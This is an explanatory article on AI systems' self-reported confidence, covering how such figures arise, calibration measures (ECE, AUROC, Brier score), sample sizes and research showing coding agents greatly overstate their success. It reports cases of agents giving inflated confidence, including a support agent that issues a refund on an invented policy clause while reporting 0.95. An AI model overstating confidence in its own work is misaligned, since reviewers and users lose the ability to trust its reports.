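# Why reviewers ignore an AI system's self-reported confidence, and what calibrating it against outcomes requires

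## What a confidence figure claims, and the argument that it is decorative

Self-reported confidence is an AI system's own estimate, given as a figure or label, of how likely its output is to be correct. Chatbots, document-reading tools and programs that write or review software all produce it. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits software with little supervision, submits a change to a company's billing code with the note "92% confident". A reviewer, who must accept, check or reject the change, has to decide whether to read it closely. At face value, the note means that about 92 of every 100 changes like this one are correct, so the reviewer can weigh an 8% risk of a fault against half an hour of careful reading. But if nobody has ever checked the agent's figures against how its changes turned out, the 8% is a guess of unknown accuracy.

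A confidence figure is easy to produce. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* is a guide for companies that want to run an AI reviewer on their own servers. One line of its prompt instructs the model to give a verdict on the whole change and "a confidence score between 0 and 1". The output template also requires a confidence number for each finding but doesn't define what that number refers to. A script copies the numbers into the comments that reviewers read. The only check on the numbers is the template's requirement that each be between 0 and 1, and no step in the guide records whether a finding was right.

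### Where the figure comes from

One of four common ways to get a confidence figure is to ask the model. After answering, the model is told to give a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", which it generates like any other text. Researchers call the result verbalized or stated confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) told their models to provide the probability that the answer was correct.

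Developers can also calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, averaged the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, using the geometric mean so that long answers did not score low merely for being long. The result is a real measurement, but only of how probable the words are, and it depends heavily on the text that comes before them. When Kim and Kang scored the same answers from five models, the average figure was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

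A third kind of figure measures agreement among repeated answers. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes a version in which researchers ask the model the same question about 20 times and take the share of replies that match, so 14 matches give 0.7. But a model with a firm misconception will repeat it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that for four of one model's nine wrong answers to trivia questions, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

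Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past outcomes, meaning whether each output turned out right or wrong on evidence other than the system's own opinion. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions small add-on programs that learn from a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Renovate's *Merge Confidence*, a badge on proposed updates to third-party software packages, is a simpler relative based on records of events rather than a language model's opinion. Renovate calculates it from the age of the release, the share of users who have adopted it and the share of updates that passed their tests. The company keeps the formula private and puts no percentages on the levels, which run from "Low" to "Very High".

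Products usually use stated confidence, often because no other measure is available. Asking for it takes only a line in the prompt. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) calls stated confidence the "predominant paradigm" for models that outsiders can reach only through text. Generating twenty answers to see whether they agree costs about twenty times as much as generating one, and answers written in code are hard to compare because two correct changes may have almost no lines in common. A trained predictor needs known outcomes, which a team launching a product does not have.

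This kind of confidence figure is also the easiest to mistake for a measurement, because a number like 92% looks precise to one percentage point. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%. A reviewer who reads the change marked 92% before the one marked 95% may be acting on a meaningless difference.

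### Severity, importance and tone

Confidence concerns whether a claim is true, and severity concerns how much harm follows if it is. A warning that a change leaks passwords, for example, can be severe but doubtful. Products do not always keep the two apart. Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review* describes a "Confidence Score" from 0 to 5 that the company's review tool calculates from the severity and number of the issues it has found, the complexity of the change and its fit with the existing code. The score is a grade for the change, so a change with one undoubted security hole should score low, however sure the finding. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes an option, still in beta, that approves a change automatically if it scores a clean 5, though the company recommends it only for low-risk changes. OpenAI's example prints confidence and priority on separate lines, so a reviewer can see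 that they differ.

A decision's importance depends on its consequences, whatever the odds of getting it right. In a post on iamstackwell-com.pages.dev, a writer who sells advice on controlling AI agents says the same confidence might be enough to let an agent draft an email but far too low to let it send one.

Tone is how sure the wording sounds, and it can differ from the stated confidence figure. A model can write that a change "definitely" fixes a crash and then, when asked, put its confidence at 60%. But the tone and the figure may share a source. Xia and colleagues studied models whose training data are public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for confidence, then estimated which group had more influence on the figure. In OLMo2-13B, it was more often the texts about confidence, while in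 the smaller OLMo2-7B it was more often the texts about the subject. The researchers worry that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and their results support this for some models but not others.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single change is either right or wrong, so it can hardly refute the confidence figure attached to it, and testing an agent's confidence takes many changes. The agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of outputs that prove correct at that confidence. Of 100 changes marked 92%, about 92 should be correct. If only 70 are, the agent is overconfident.

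Discrimination is how well the figure separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. An agent can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose 80% of an agent's changes are correct and it marks every one "80%". It is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer learns only the base rate (the share of all its outputs that are correct), not which change to open first. Suppose another agent marks all its correct changes 99% and all its wrong ones 95%. It discriminates perfectly, but every change marked 95% is wrong, so a reviewer who trusted that figure would approve errors. Discrimination helps a reviewer decide what to read first, and calibration helps them decide whether a change needs reading at all. The next section gives the formal measures.

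Companies sometimes report discrimination in a way that readers could mistake for calibration. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that the coding agent Devin would rate its confidence in a task green, yellow or red, and that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged change, one that the project had accepted into its code. This claim is about discrimination, because it would hold whether green tasks succeeded 80% of the time and red ones 40%, or green tasks 20% and red ones 10%. Merging is also only a proxy outcome, an easily recorded stand-in for correctness, because people do merge faulty changes and reject sound ones.

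### The argument in six premises

The complaint that these figures are decoration comes mostly from people who build software with language models. Its fullest statement is tianpan.co's *The Confidence Score Your Users Learned to Ignore*, an opinion piece on a software blog. In its telling, a team puts "92%" beside every answer, the agent is confidently wrong for the third time, and users quietly stop reading the number. The post on iamstackwell-com.pages.dev calls a score that helps with no decision "decorative math". Neither writer offers measurements of how reviewers behave, so the posts are evidence that practitioners hold this view and not that the view is right. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

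1. The model does not derive its figure from a record of outcomes.
2. So the figure departs from outcomes.
3. Reviewers meet outputs that carry high confidence and are wrong.
4. They conclude that the figure tells them nothing.
5. The figure stops affecting their decisions.
6. Only tying the figure to recorded outcomes restores its use.

Premises 3 and 4 hold only if reviewers learn the outcomes. Someone who approves the billing change and moves to another team may never hear that it double-charged customers in March. That person still finds "92%" credible, and the danger is too much trust. The iamstackwell post also describes this problem, saying that people who see "94% confident" stop asking whether the data behind the output were stale. tianpan.co presents the two complaints as stages of one process, in which users first trust the figure too much, then run into errors, waver for a while,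 and give up on it. This may happen in some workplaces, but it depends on how soon errors are discovered and who hears about them.

For stated confidence, premise 1 fits what researchers have found inside models, though the figure is not arbitrary. Kumaran and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces it. A confidence signal forms just after the answer, before anyone asks for a figure, and the model uses that signal when asked. The signal accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, against 10% for token probabilities. So the model does evaluate its answer in some way, but nothing in the account involves a record of how similar answers turned out. In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) let models later decide whether to keep or withdraw an answer. Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better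 than it predicted whether the answer was right.

The inference marked by "so" in premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a figure with no record behind it can still agree with outcomes, as an old mechanic's hunch can. Measurement can show whether it does. On the 100 trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well in both model families they tested. But when they asked for it again in equivalent words, the figure for the same answers moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

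There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4, because some high-confidence answers will be wrong even when the figure is calibrated. Of 40 answers marked 92%, about three should be wrong, so a user who stops reading the figure after the third mistake might be ignoring a well-calibrated one. The tianpan.co story omits how many answers the user had seen by then, so we can't tell whether the user was right to stop.

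Premise 5 is about people, but software can act on a confidence figure that no person reads. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin with more than 438,000 installations, scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. Reviewers don't see the rest in the comments, so they have little chance to find out whether those findings were right. tianpan.co's *The Confidence-Score Tax* (2026) criticizes teams that add a confidence field, never compare it with correctness and then use it to route live traffic. tianpan.co's *Your Model's Confidence Score Is a Vibe, Not a Probability* (2026) describes a support agent that may issue a refund only when its confidence is at least 90%. The agent reports 0.95, which meets the threshold, and issues a refund based on a policy clause that the model invented.

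Premise 6 goes further than the practitioners do. The tianpan.co post on ignored scores allows a figure if the team keeps testing it against known answers, but also recommends hiding the number or replacing it with a label such as "verify this". Using the label still requires outcome data, since someone has to know where accuracy drops off. The iamstackwell post recommends showing reviewers how old the data are, which fields are missing and how risky the action is, and using fixed rules on those points to decide what needs review. In OpenAI Academy's *Confidence scoring and skill hardening with Codex* (2026), Bryant McCombs describes a use of stated confidence that doesn't depend on the number. He asks the model what keeps it from being 100% confident, then has it look those things up or cut the doubtful parts. He says this is not much of a quantitative metric.

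## What calibration means and how it is checked

To test premise 2, that the figure departs from outcomes, someone has to collect a batch of outputs, find out which were right and compare the results with the figures the agent gave. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each output. Yet few developers publish the comparison. The two researchers reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found scores on dozens of tests but no calibration results.

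The formal definition is short. Let C be the figure an agent attaches to an output, and let Z be 1 if the output turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The agent is perfectly calibrated if, for every figure c that it uses, a share c of the outputs marked c is right:

Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this definition to the confidence figures that language models state in their answers. An agent can meet the definition without being good at its job. For example, an agent that is right one time in ten and always states 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

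Calibration matters because missed faults take some teams longer to repair than others. Suppose reading a change takes half an hour and always reveals a fault if there is one, while a missed fault takes five hours to repair. Reading then saves time on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. For a team whose missed faults take fifty hours to repair, the threshold is 1%. Both teams can apply their own thresholds to the same calibrated figure. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this advantage of calibrated probabilities in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. If the figure is miscalibrated, both teams apply their thresholds to an incorrect estimate of the risk.

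### The reliability table and diagram

Suppose a coding agent has rated 200 changes and the company has since established which were correct. The agent used only three figures, a mild simplification given how few values the models in Dai and Wang's tests favoured. Sorting the changes by figure gives a reliability table:

| Stated confidence | Changes | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
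| 95% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 18 | 22 | 45% | 15 points |
| All (average 83.5%) | 200 | 124 | 76 | 62% | 21.5 points |

The agent is overconfident at every level. A reviewer who applied the 10% threshold and trusted the agent's figures would skip the 100 changes marked 95%, expecting to miss about 5 faults, but would miss 30.

A reliability diagram plots this table, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. This agent's three points lie well below the diagonal, at 45, 60 and 70% on the vertical axis. Its changes are more often correct when its stated confidence is higher, but accuracy rises by only 25 percentage points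 while stated confidence rises by 35. When an agent uses many different confidence figures, the person checking groups similar ones into bins, such as 90 to 100%, and plots one point per bin.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually condense the diagram into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, they take the gap between average stated confidence and share correct, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all outputs:

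0.50 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.215

The agent's confidence figures are off by 21.5 points on average. The ECE alone doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Here every gap comes from overconfidence, so the ECE equals average confidence (83.5%) minus accuracy (62%).

ECE also treats a gap of 5 points as equally bad wherever it occurs. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap near certainty is far more dangerous. Among the 40 changes marked 60%, a calibrated agent would have about 16 faults, but this one had 22, about 1.4 times as many. Among the 100 marked 95%, it would have about 5, but this one had 30, six times as many. Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, counts each wrong output as 1/(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, and each right one as zero, then averages over all outputs. A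 calibrated agent should score about 1. Here a wrong change counts as 20 if marked 95%, 5 if marked 80% and 2.5 if marked 60%, and the agent scores 3.9.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also prove that a set of confidence figures can have an almost perfect ECE and an arbitrarily large ratio, because one wrong answer marked 99.9999% barely changes the ECE. But their ratio requires every figure to be below 100%, so it cannot be applied directly to models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro that often state 100%.

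A more basic weakness of ECE is that an agent can get a perfect score of zero by stating its base rate on every change. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state better confidence, therefore reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE.

### AUROC

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one correct and one wrong output at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence. Ties count as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct output ranks above every wrong one.

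The example has 124 correct changes and 76 wrong ones, so there are 124 × 76 = 9,424 possible pairs:

- In 4,012 pairs the correct change has the higher figure (70 × 46, plus 36 × 22).
- In 3,360 pairs the two figures are equal.
- In the other 2,052 pairs the wrong change has the higher figure.

AUROC is therefore (4,012 + 1,680) / 9,424, or about 0.60. More than a third of the pairs are ties because the agent uses only three values.

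AUROC depends only on the order of the figures. If the agent had written 99, 98 and 97% instead of 95, 80 and 60%, the score would be the same, although the figures would be even less accurate. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration measures in deployment. But the order is all that matters to a reviewer with time to read only 40 of the 200 changes. The 40 marked 60% contain 22 faults, while 40 picked at random would contain about 15.

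### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A correct change marked 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, while a wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The average over all 200 changes is 0.274, which is worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by marking every change 50%, whatever the outcomes.

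A little algebra shows what the score rewards. In a group where the agent states c and a share p is correct, the average squared error is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

For the changes marked 95%, that is 0.0625 + 0.21 = 0.2725. The second term depends only on how mixed the group's outcomes are, so changing the stated confidence doesn't affect it. The first term is zero when c equals p. An agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true chance, and statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper".

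In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the whole score into three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Squared gap between stated confidence and share correct | 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.15² | 0.048 |
| Resolution | Squared distance of each group's share correct from the base rate | 0.5 × 0.08² + 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.17² | 0.009 |
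| Base-rate uncertainty | How mixed the outcomes are overall | 0.62 × 0.38 | 0.236 |

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. To four decimals, 0.0478 − 0.0091 + 0.2356 = 0.2743. (Murphy's own name for the calibration error is "reliability", which is confusing because a low value is the good one.)

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes a way to get the same parts without remembering the formulas. The method computes the Brier score three times, first with the figures as stated (0.274 here), then with each figure replaced by its group's actual accuracy (0.227), and finally with every figure replaced by the base rate (0.236). The calibration error is the first score minus the second, the resolution is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty is the third.

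The base-rate score is a natural benchmark because anyone who knows the agent's overall record can achieve it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a useful forecast needs more resolution than calibration error. This agent has about five times as much calibration error as resolution, so by this measure the company would do better to replace the agent's figures with a constant 62% for every change.

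### Calibrated but hardly informative

The company could also use its records to correct the figures, replacing 95% with 70%, 80% with 60% and 60% with 45%. On these 200 changes, the ECE falls from 0.215 to zero. But the Brier score falls only to 0.227, which is 4% better than the 0.236 from giving every change 62%. AUROC stays at 0.60 because the changes keep the same order.

The value of that 4% depends on the decision. The reviewer with the 10% threshold now knows not to skip the top group. But a plain "62%" would have led to the same decision, because even the best group has a 30% chance of a fault. Only a reviewer whose threshold lies between 30% and 55% would read some groups and skip others. The reviewer who can read just 40 changes gains nothing from the correction, because the original figures already ranked those 40 last.

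Measurements on real systems show the same pattern. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. Correcting the rain network against known outcomes cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but its Brier score only from 0.153 to 0.142. Correcting the loan network cut its ECE from 0.064 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.142 to 0.137. The ECE fell more than tenfold for both networks, so on its own it would overstate how much their predictions improved.

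ECE can even favour the less useful of two confidence measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten repeated answers, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and 842 questions that had both measures. Stated confidence had half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but also half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models had answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and stated confidence, once calibrated, mostly stayed close to that base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 50%. Its ECE was therefore low, but it gave little help in picking out the right answers.

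### Shifted, flat and inverted figures

A figure can fail in ways that call for different remedies. The example agent's figures are mainly shifted: they are too high, but in the right order. A flat figure is the same for every change. An inverted one is higher for the worse changes. To compare them, keep the same 200 changes in their three groups and alter only the figures:

| Agent's figures | 100 changes, 70% correct | 60 changes, 60% correct | 40 changes, 45% correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
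|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 95% | 80% | 60% | 0.215 | 0.60 | 0.274 |
| Flat | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Inverted | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.210 | 0.40 | 0.294 |
| Corrected | 70% | 60% | 45% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.227 |

A company can use its own records to correct confidence figures that are consistently too high or too low, as long as the agent keeps making the same kind of error. But if the agent writes "95%" on every change and 62% of them turn out to be correct, relabeling them all "62%" won't help the company tell which changes are more likely to be correct. For that it needs other information, such as test results or agreement among repeated attempts.

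An inverted confidence figure is the most dangerous kind to trust, because a reviewer who relies on it checks the best changes first. ECE barely distinguishes the inverted agent (0.210) from the shifted one (0.215). Resolution can't be used to detect inversion, because squaring removes the direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns 1 to every negative case and 0 to every positive one, and so has both the highest possible resolution and the highest possible calibration error. Inversion can be detected from an AUROC below 0.5 or from a reliability diagram whose points slope downwards.

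In principle, confidence figures that run opposite to accuracy are as informative as figures that are merely shifted. A reviewer who learned to read this agent's "95%" as 45% and its "60%" as 70% would get the same Brier score of 0.227. But the usual correction methods assume that accuracy rises with confidence, so they would map both figures to the same value instead of reversing their order. That assumption is often sensible, because in a small sample accuracy may fall as confidence rises just by chance.

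### How far 200 outcomes can be trusted

If the agent produced another 100 changes with 95% confidence, it would probably not get exactly 70 right again. The usual margin of error for a share p among n independent outcomes is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 9 points for 70 out of 100. The agent's true accuracy when it reports 95% is therefore plausibly between 61% and 79%. Even 79% is far below 95%, so 100 outcomes are enough to show that the agent is overconfident at this level.

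The results are less conclusive at the other levels. The 40 changes marked 60% were 45% accurate, with a margin of 15 points, so the agent could still be calibrated at that level. The 10-point difference in accuracy between the changes marked 95% and those marked 80% also has a margin of 15 points, so it may not be real. AUROC is uncertain too. A standard formula in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible range of roughly 0.52 to 0.68. The 200 changes therefore show that the agent is overconfident, but its confidence figures might discriminate fairly well or hardly at all.

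Solving the margin-of-error formula for sample size gives the number of outcomes needed. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 cases, and to within 2 points about 864. For an accuracy of 70%, a margin of 5 points takes 323 cases. Each confidence level the agent reports needs its own sample, so if the agent marks only one change in five "90%", collecting 138 of them takes about 690 changes. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, and five changes that fail because the agent misread one specification are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A larger sample does not help if the company learns only about certain kinds of outcome.

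### Sample sizes in clinical research

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for longer, because hospitals use models that estimate a patient's risk of deterioration or death. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) gave an older rule of thumb in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, advising at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. An event is the outcome the model predicts, such as a death. For a coding agent, the natural equivalent is a wrong change. The example has only 76 wrong changes, which is below the minimum of 100.

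Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The model was perfectly calibrated by design, yet among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies. A company that checked a perfectly calibrated agent on 100 changes could get an equally misleading result.

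They recommend choosing how precisely to measure each aspect of performance, calculating the sample that each requires, and taking the largest. For the covid model, these were some of the results:

| Measure | What it shows | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| c statistic | Discrimination (the same as AUROC) | 347 |
| Observed/expected ratio | Whether predictions are too high or too low overall | 423 |
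| Calibration slope | Whether predictions are too extreme or too timid | 949 |

The calibration slope, which determines the total here, comes from fitting a line to actual risk against predicted risk, both in log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For the coding agent it is about 0.4, because its figures vary much more than the actual risks of its changes. Riley and colleagues found that even with 949 patients, the observed risk would vary by 5 to 15 points from study to study across most of the range. Raising the number to 2,137 would narrow this only to 5 to 10 points, and they thought the increase hard to justify.

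More recently, Sadatsafavi and colleagues returned to the covid model with slightly different inputs, for which the method of Riley and colleagues gives a sample size of 1,056 patients. A study would need 1,181 to be 90% sure of reaching the intended precision, but they concluded that 522 would be enough if the aim is to decide well whether to use the model. Increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 would bring an expected gain of only 8.8% in net benefit, a measure that weighs the patients a model helps against those it sends for unnecessary treatment. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, adapt the calculations to models that people use with a cut-off, like the one in Anthropic's code review plugin.

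Checking calibration requires a much larger sample when the outcome is rare. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* concerns a model of suicide risk after self-harm, where the expected suicide rate was 0.6%. At that rate, a sample of 16,130 people would contain only about 97 suicides. The same problem arises with accurate agents, since one that is wrong in 1% of its changes has to produce 10,000 changes to yield 100 errors to study.

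Clinical guidance on sample size applies only roughly to language models. Clinical risk models usually produce a wide spread of probabilities, while language models tend to give a few round figures, so an agent could need a larger or smaller sample. As a rough guide, a hundred outcomes can expose gross overconfidence, but showing that an agent is well calibrated takes at least several hundred, and often a thousand or more. A developer may replace the model before a company has gathered a thousand outcomes.

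### Why ECE depends on bins and comes out too high

ECE can also overstate miscalibration in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives the same three figures to 200 changes, the share of correct changes in each group will usually differ slightly from the stated figure by chance. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the gaps can't cancel out, and the agent's ECE will average about 0.03 even though the true value is zero. Using more bins increases this error because each bin then holds fewer changes.

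*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a million simulated samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated image classifier. The standard method, with 15 bins of equal width, consistently gave a large error when the true error was zero. In another simulation, fewer than 500 cases were enough to reliably tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one only if the error was more than 10 points, and detecting an error of 2 points took over 10,000 cases. The example agent's ECE of 0.215 is far too large to be a small-sample artifact. But a few hundred cases would provide very little evidence for a vendor's claim to have cut ECE from 0.04 to 0.02.

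The choice of bins can change ECE even when the data stay the same. For the inverted agent above, ECE is 0.21 with a separate bin for each confidence figure. It drops to 0.11 with all 200 changes in one bin, because overconfidence on the worst changes partly cancels underconfidence on the best. Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared stated confidence with a predictor trained on the models' internal activity. With 15 bins, the predictor's ECE was 0.050, clearly worse than the 0.037 for stated confidence. With 10 bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.034 and 0.033.

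Several alternatives reduce these problems. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also devised a version of ECE that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. When they used it to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers, it matched their best estimate of the right choice seven times, while the standard ECE did so three times. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the upward bias to using the same data to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap. It proposes measuring the gap on fresh data, where a poor estimate of accuracy can only make the result too low. For an agent that reports only a few confidence figures, the simplest solution is to give each figure its own bin and publish the whole table with the counts.

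### Opposite errors in subgroups

An agent can pass all these checks and still be consistently overconfident or underconfident about particular kinds of work. Suppose that, of the 100 changes the corrected agent marks 70%, 50 edit documentation and 50 alter a database. If 45 of the documentation edits and 25 of the database changes are correct, the total is 70 out of 100, as stated. But a reviewer who relies on the 70% will be too suspicious of the documentation edits, 90% of which are correct, and far too trusting of the database changes, half of which are faulty.

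A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular topics, because the formal definition averages over all answers given the same confidence score. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that is overconfident about its academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Correcting the overall calibration may not fix this. In one case in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), a standard correction improved overall calibration, but the measure of hidden differences between subgroups rose from 0.95 to 1.14. A correction that took the subgroups into account reduced it to zero.

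In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve language models on four sets of questions to find out how common the problem is. For each answer, they subtracted the stated probability from the outcome. They then trained a program to place questions with similar errors close together, so they did not have to choose subgroups in advance. By averaging the errors of neighbouring questions, they found regions where a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. On artificial data with known errors, the method recovered the pattern with a correlation of 0.95.

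Some models were overconfident to much the same degree in every region, so the overall figure described their calibration fairly well. But in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, calibration error was at least 6 points higher in the worst region than overall. These regions held 41% of the questions on average. In several model families, the larger models had more uneven errors than the smaller ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used models before the further training that turns them into assistants, and took their confidence from computed probabilities, so the numbers may differ for the stated confidence of a commercial agent.

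The stronger requirement, which researchers call multicalibration, is that the figure must match outcomes within each of many subgroups, including overlapping ones. Hullman and colleagues warn that it needs too much data to be practical in many common settings. Three figures and four kinds of change already make twelve groups, which would need 1,656 outcomes at 138 each. A company with 200 outcomes has to pick the one or two divisions it has most reason to worry about, such as database changes against everything else. A difference as large as 90% against 50% is obvious from 50 changes of each kind, but the company would need more than 300 of each to have a good chance of noticing a difference of 10 points.

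## How far AI systems' stated confidence departs from outcomes, and why

Coding agents can be very overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that finished software changes were correct, then compared the estimates with test results. The models' average estimates ranged from 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the changes passed. With other models and easier tasks, the gap is smaller, and sometimes the models are underconfident, so no single number describes how overconfident AI systems are.

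### Coding agents before, during and after the work

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to software projects. The average task required edits to 107 lines in about four files, and an agent had up to 15 minutes for each task. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the change and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but not the test results.

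Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate before the work began, at three points during it, and once the change was finished. In a variant of the final review, they told the model to look for bugs first. The average estimates were roughly as follows:

| Model | Changes that passed | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
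| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A reviewer who relied on these estimates would be falsely reassured far more often than falsely alarmed. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed changes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful changes were below 30%.

Tests can reject a correct change. But for this to explain the whole gap between the confidence models stated after the work and the test results, between 47% and 71% of the failed changes would have to be correct, depending on the model.

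The estimates also did little to separate good changes from bad ones. For estimates made after the work, AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With only 100 tasks, the plausible range for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.40, 0.36 and 0.65 in the same order. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every change would have scored much better, at 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17.

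For all three models, the estimates had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, when there was a finished change to inspect, although the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, citing the risk that the agent might get the exact name of the setting wrong. After reading the finished code, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

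Confidence fell during the work for successes and failures alike. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger on tasks where it went on to succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same stretch.

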